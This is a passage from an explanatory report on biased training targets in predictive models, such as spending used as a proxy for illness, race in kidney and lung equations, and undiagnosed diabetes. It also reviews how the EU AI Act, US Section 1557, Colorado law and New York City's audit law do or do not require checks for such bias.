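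The developer has to supply the missing knowledge. Mikhaeil and colleagues simulated their data, so they knew the true values and centred the model's starting ranges on them. The model then predicted offending about as well as one trained on the true outcomes, and its errors did not vary with neighbourhood. Two ordinary models trained on arrests did worse.

When the researchers next gave the model a wrong value for either β or γ, it became less accurate. A wrong β also brought back errors that varied by neighbourhood. This is a serious obstacle in practice, because nobody can measure how true offending relates to policing. Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that any prediction of crime from arrests will depend on prior assumptions about crime.

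#### Undiagnosed diabetes

Diabetes is a more promising case because blood tests can find people whom doctors have missed. Mikhaeil and colleagues cite an estimate that 29% of Americans with diabetes who lack health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those who have it. If doctors never diagnose diabetes in healthy people, then

true rate = diagnosed rate / (1 − share undiagnosed)

Suppose 7.1% of uninsured people and 8.4% of insured people have a diagnosis, but 29% of cases among uninsured people and 16% among insured people are undiagnosed. Dividing the diagnosis rates by the shares of cases that are diagnosed, 0.71 and 0.84, gives a true rate of 10% in both groups, although the diagnoses made uninsured people look healthier. A developer who wrongly assumed that 16% of cases were undiagnosed in both groups would estimate a rate of 8.5% for uninsured people, while one who guessed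 that half of their cases were undiagnosed would estimate 14.2%.

The researchers' model applies the same idea to individuals by giving each person a hidden severity score. People have diabetes if their score is above zero, but doctors diagnose them only if it passes a higher threshold, which is higher still for the uninsured.

The test used a national health survey that records both diagnoses and blood sugar. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and adding insurance status made their predictions worse. The measurement model also used insurance status, but its predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood results. The estimates of undiagnosed diabetes came from earlier rounds of the same survey, so the researchers knew the errors they were correcting unusually well.

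Developers who know less about the proxy's errors can try a range of assumptions about them and report how much the predictions change. This may show that the proxy is too unreliable to use. Training directly on the proxy still assumes that its errors are unrelated to the inputs.

### Changing the weight of each case

Another correction keeps the recorded labels but changes how much each training case counts. In Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum's (2020) method, the developer chooses a fairness rule that the true outcomes should satisfy, such as equal shares of positive labels in each group. The developer then trains a model, measures how far it breaks the rule, gives more weight to positive cases from the disadvantaged group, and repeats the process. Jiang and Nachum prove that training with suitable weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, provided that the true labels satisfy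 the rule and the recorded ones depart from them as little as the bias allows. The first condition can easily fail. In the invented audit described earlier, illness was more common in Group B, but the two groups had equal shares of "high need" labels, so applying this method with the equal-shares rule would have changed nothing.

### Should the model know a person's group?

A measurement model may need a person's group as an input if the errors in the record depend on that group. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that using this information can be unlawful when the group is protected. Researchers also disagree about whether medical models should use race when the target is sound.

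#### The case for including race

Alex Chohlas-Wood, Madison Coots, Sharad Goel and Julian Nyarko argue in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) that leaving out race can harm the patients this is supposed to protect. They give the example of diabetes, which is more common among Asian Americans than among White Americans of the same age and body mass index. A model without race is therefore miscalibrated by group, underestimating the risk for Asian patients and overestimating it for White patients.

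Suppose that among people of a certain age and weight, 2% of Asian patients and 1% of White patients have undiagnosed diabetes, and that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. If 10% of these people are Asian and the rest are White, a model that doesn't use race estimates everyone's risk at 1.1%. Nobody gets screened, although the Asian patients would benefit. A model that uses race would recommend screening only the Asian patients.

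This argument depends on having the right target, such as a blood test result. If doctors miss more cases in one group and the model learns from their diagnoses, including race as an input would help it reproduce the error, as the postcode did in the earlier example.

The practical benefit of including race may also be small. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), Coots, Goel and two other researchers found that most people get the same recommendation with or without race in the model. Those whose recommendation changes tend to be near the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening nearly balance. A health system might reasonably decide that the gain does not justify treating patients differently by race.

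#### Kidney function

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the research data filtered blood faster on average than other participants with the same creatinine level.

The multiplier could delay care. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated filtration falls to 20. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 before the adjustment would have 20.9 after it, and would have to get sicker to qualify.

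Critics objected that race is a social category and that a single multiplier cannot fit everyone in it. The usual explanation for the multiplier, that Black people have more muscle and so produce more creatinine, had little evidence. In 2021, a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that does not use race.

Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared the options with direct measurements of filtration. The table gives the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

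| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the race multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation is about as far off for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and it is less accurate for everyone else. The difference between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. Kidney disease is therefore less likely to go unnoticed in Black patients and more likely to in others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, improved accuracy and reduced the difference between groups without using race.

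James Diao and colleagues (2021) estimated that simply dropping the old multiplier would raise the share of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 14.9% to 18.4%. Earlier diagnosis can bring earlier treatment, but underestimating kidney function can also lead doctors to withhold a useful drug or reject a healthy kidney donor.

From January 2023, the American transplant network required hospitals to restore waiting time that Black patients had lost because of the old equations. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time, according to the Associated Press. Because donated kidneys are scarce, this change also moves other patients down the list.

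#### Lung function

Doctors judge a patient's breathing by comparing their test result with the expected result for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for calculating the expected result also used race and set it lower for Black people, so a Black patient could be considered healthy with the same test result that would classify a White patient as impaired.

Here the standard itself may be biased. Pollution, poverty and poor childhood health can damage people's lungs without causing a diagnosed disease. If those harms are more common among Black people, a separate standard based on their average treats some of the damage as normal.

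In 2024, Diao and colleagues compared lung-function equations with and without race using data on 369,077 people. Removing race would increase the number of Black Americans classified as having one broad type of breathing impairment by 141% and reduce the number of White Americans classified as having it by 69%. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. Being classified as impaired does not always benefit a person, because it can also disqualify them from a job that requires healthy lungs.

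The lung equations with and without race predicted symptoms, later illness and death about equally well, so accuracy gives little reason to keep race in them. Accuracy does give some reason to use race in a diabetes model trained on blood tests. Race also made the kidney equation more accurate, but measuring the patient's own cystatin C can provide much of the same improvement.

### Why don't equal rates fix a wrong target?

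Developers can force a model to select equal shares of each group, or to make errors at equal rates, but neither rule changes what the model predicts. Suppose a care programme ranks patients by predicted spending. One patient in Group B has five chronic conditions but costs $4,000 a year because she has no transport to the clinic. Another patient in the group has two conditions and costs $6,000. If the programme reserves more places for Group B, the patient with two conditions still ranks higher. Some people in the group gain, but the sickest still miss out. A model trained to predict illness could rank the patient with five conditions higher.

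Equal shares can also be the wrong goal when one group has a greater need, as in the lung cancer screening example.

Equal error rates do not help either if developers measure them against the same faulty record, because missing someone with an undiagnosed illness then does not count as an error.

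## Who is required to carry out these checks, and do they?

Few organisations have to audit their data or test their models group by group, and published results are scarce even where the law calls for them. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest requirement, but it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The United States has no general equivalent, but it has a federal rule for health care providers, a New York City law on hiring software and a Colorado law that starts in January 2027.

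| Law | Status in December 2026 | What someone must calculate | Does it reach the choice of target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | No set measure | Yes, in general terms |
| US health anti-discrimination rule (Section 1557) | In force | No set measure | Not expressly |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Each group's selection rate, compared with the highest | No |
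| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Nothing | No |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit, policing and public benefits, while Annex I covers products already regulated under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and as free of errors as possible.

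Article 10 also covers the choice of target, because a developer's data practices must address the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The makers of the hospital software would therefore have had to address the assumption that spending measures illness. But Article 10 does not specify how much evidence such an assumption needs, so a developer might formally comply and still use a poor target.

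It also doesn't specify which measure to use, how large the sample must be or how large a gap is acceptable, and Ceccon and colleagues criticise this vagueness. Technical standards should eventually specify some of these details, but they are late.

That delay is one of the official reasons for postponing the duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their developers later change the design significantly, so a hiring tool sold today could stay outside Article 10 for years.

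#### When may a tester use sensitive data?

EU data protection law includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation in its "special categories" of data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not included, so testing by sex and age is legally easier.

The amendments created a new Article 4a, which allows the use of special categories to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. The tester must meet all of these conditions:

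- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect people's identities.
- Only authorised people have access, and the tester documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The tester deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Written records explain why the tester needed these data.

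The original Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI, but does not require them to look for bias. The permission is already in force, so developers can start testing before Article 10 applies to them.

Article 4a also matters for checking targets, because an auditor needs health data to compare a medical label with examination results. But its ban on sharing the data may make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat a test, and a developer who has deleted the data, as the article requires, will have to collect more to test the next version of the model.

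### The American rule for health care

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The law covers any provider that takes Medicare payments, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). A 2024 rule extends the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI models.

According to a letter explaining the rule from HHS, the federal health department, providers must keep looking for the risk of discrimination in tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce that risk. The rule does not specify how to look for it, so a hospital could comply without calculating any error rates.

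A federal court cancelled parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the cancelled provisions, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

The duty to look for risk depends on a tool's inputs, which are a poor guide to whether its target is biased. The hospital software used age and sex, so the duty would cover it today, even though the software never received a patient's race. Removing age and sex might take it outside the duty, unless a regulator decided that some of its diagnoses measure disability, but spending would remain its target. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have less reason to look for a problem.

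### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Developers who choose a biased target seldom intend to harm anyone, so the legal theory that best fits such cases is disparate impact. Under this theory, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

In April 2025, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, moved to close pending complaints that were based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

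The underlying statutes remain in force despite these decisions. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue. But applicants see only their own rejections, and the employer or vendor holds the records that would show a group gap. Losing federal investigators therefore matters more here than it would for open discrimination.

### Colorado's repeal

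Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. The replacement law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

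Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell the businesses that use their tools about intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Those businesses must tell people when a tool will influence an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or health care. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must explain the tool's part in it. The person can then correct factual errors in their data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

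These rights would do little for someone harmed by a biased target. A patient whose care costs less because she has no transport to the clinic can't correct her spending record, because it is accurate. The law also excludes predictions and scores from the right to correction. A human reviewer must have access to the categories of inputs and the main factors behind a score, but the law does not list the training target as something to disclose. A developer would have to report a biased target as a limitation if they knew about it, but not if they had never checked for bias.

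The state's attorney general enforces the law but must first give a business 60 days to fix the problem, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The law creates no new right to sue, though existing discrimination laws still apply.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the only one of the four that specifies a calculation. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor check it each year, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates

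impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover age or disability, and it sets no pass mark, although people often compare the results with the federal benchmark of 0.8.

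The invented results below are for a model trained on managers' ratings that understate the quality of women's work. They include how many applicants could do the job well, which an auditor would not know.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Recommended | 180 | 108 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 27% |
| Able to do the job well | 180 | 180 |
| Able and recommended | 150 | 90 |
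| Share of able applicants recommended | 83% | 50% |

The impact ratio for women is 27 / 30 = 0.90, which is above 0.8, but the model misses half of the able women and only a sixth of the able men. A perfect model would recommend 30% of the men and 45% of the women, giving men an impact ratio of 0.67, which is worse than the biased model's 0.90.

The hospital software is a real example of the same problem. It put Black patients above the automatic threshold at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. An auditor using New York's formula would have calculated a ratio of 0.63 for White patients and might have concluded that they were the disadvantaged group.

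A biased target can lower the ratio. If equal shares of men and women were able to do the job, ratings that understated women's work would tend to reduce women's selection rate. The audit would then give a useful warning, but it would not show that the ratings were the cause.

Pooling data can also hide gaps between groups. The city lets some employers rely on an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool. In the pymetrics study described earlier, the overall ratio looked acceptable even though some positions failed.

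### Do employers publish their audits?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some use no such tool and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer that considers its managers' judgement more important than the score can decide that it has nothing to publish, and outsiders usually can't check that decision.

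The city has not done much checking either. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer has used.

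Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Race is often missing from those data anyway, as it was in the pymetrics study.

### Do makers of medical AI report results by group?

The FDA reviews medical devices before sale, but its public summaries seldom show how well an AI device works for different demographic groups. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) examined 130 AI devices and found that only 17 reported considering performance in these groups. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 18.4% gave their ages.

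Manufacturers may have given the FDA results that the summaries leave out, so these figures measure public reporting, not testing. But a hospital choosing a device usually has only the public information, so it can't tell whether a test was never run or just not published.

Evidence from independent trials is also scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had evidence on outcomes that directly matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Lunde also found that most studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients and few subgroup analyses. A device that predicts a biased label could still do well in such a study.

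The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends reporting performance by subgroup. It is still a draft, and Taylor reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Like the oximeter guidance, it would not be legally binding.

### Too heavy or too weak?

Developers object to the cost of these duties. The European Parliament and Council partly agreed, saying that late standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected. The work can be substantial, as Heinke and colleagues found when documenting their diabetes dataset. But an auditor can often check a target on a few hundred people, which is a small expense for software that scores millions.

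Small samples are a more serious difficulty. In Wu and colleagues' review, the median test size was 300 patients among the devices for which it was reported. In a test of that size, a group that makes up 5% of patients would contribute about 15 people, perhaps one or two of them with the disease. If a law required a sensitivity figure for every group, many of the figures from such tests would be meaningless. New York's 2% rule avoids some of these figures by leaving out the smallest groups, but then nobody learns how the tool treats those groups. Requiring counts and confidence intervals would at least show readers which results are too uncertain to use.

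People who otherwise want stronger protection disagree about privacy. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, criticises the amendments for delaying the high-risk duties and for weakening or complicating safeguards on sensitive data. But testers need some of that data to find gaps between ethnic groups. Article 4a's strict conditions are a reasonable compromise, although they do more to protect people's records than to help outsiders verify a developer's results.

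Before using a high-risk system, certain organisations must carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment to consider whom the system could harm. The amendments kept this duty but let organisations refer to the assessments they already make under data protection law. EDRi also warns that this could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. An organisation could then describe how it secures its spending records without asking whether spending is a fair measure of illness.
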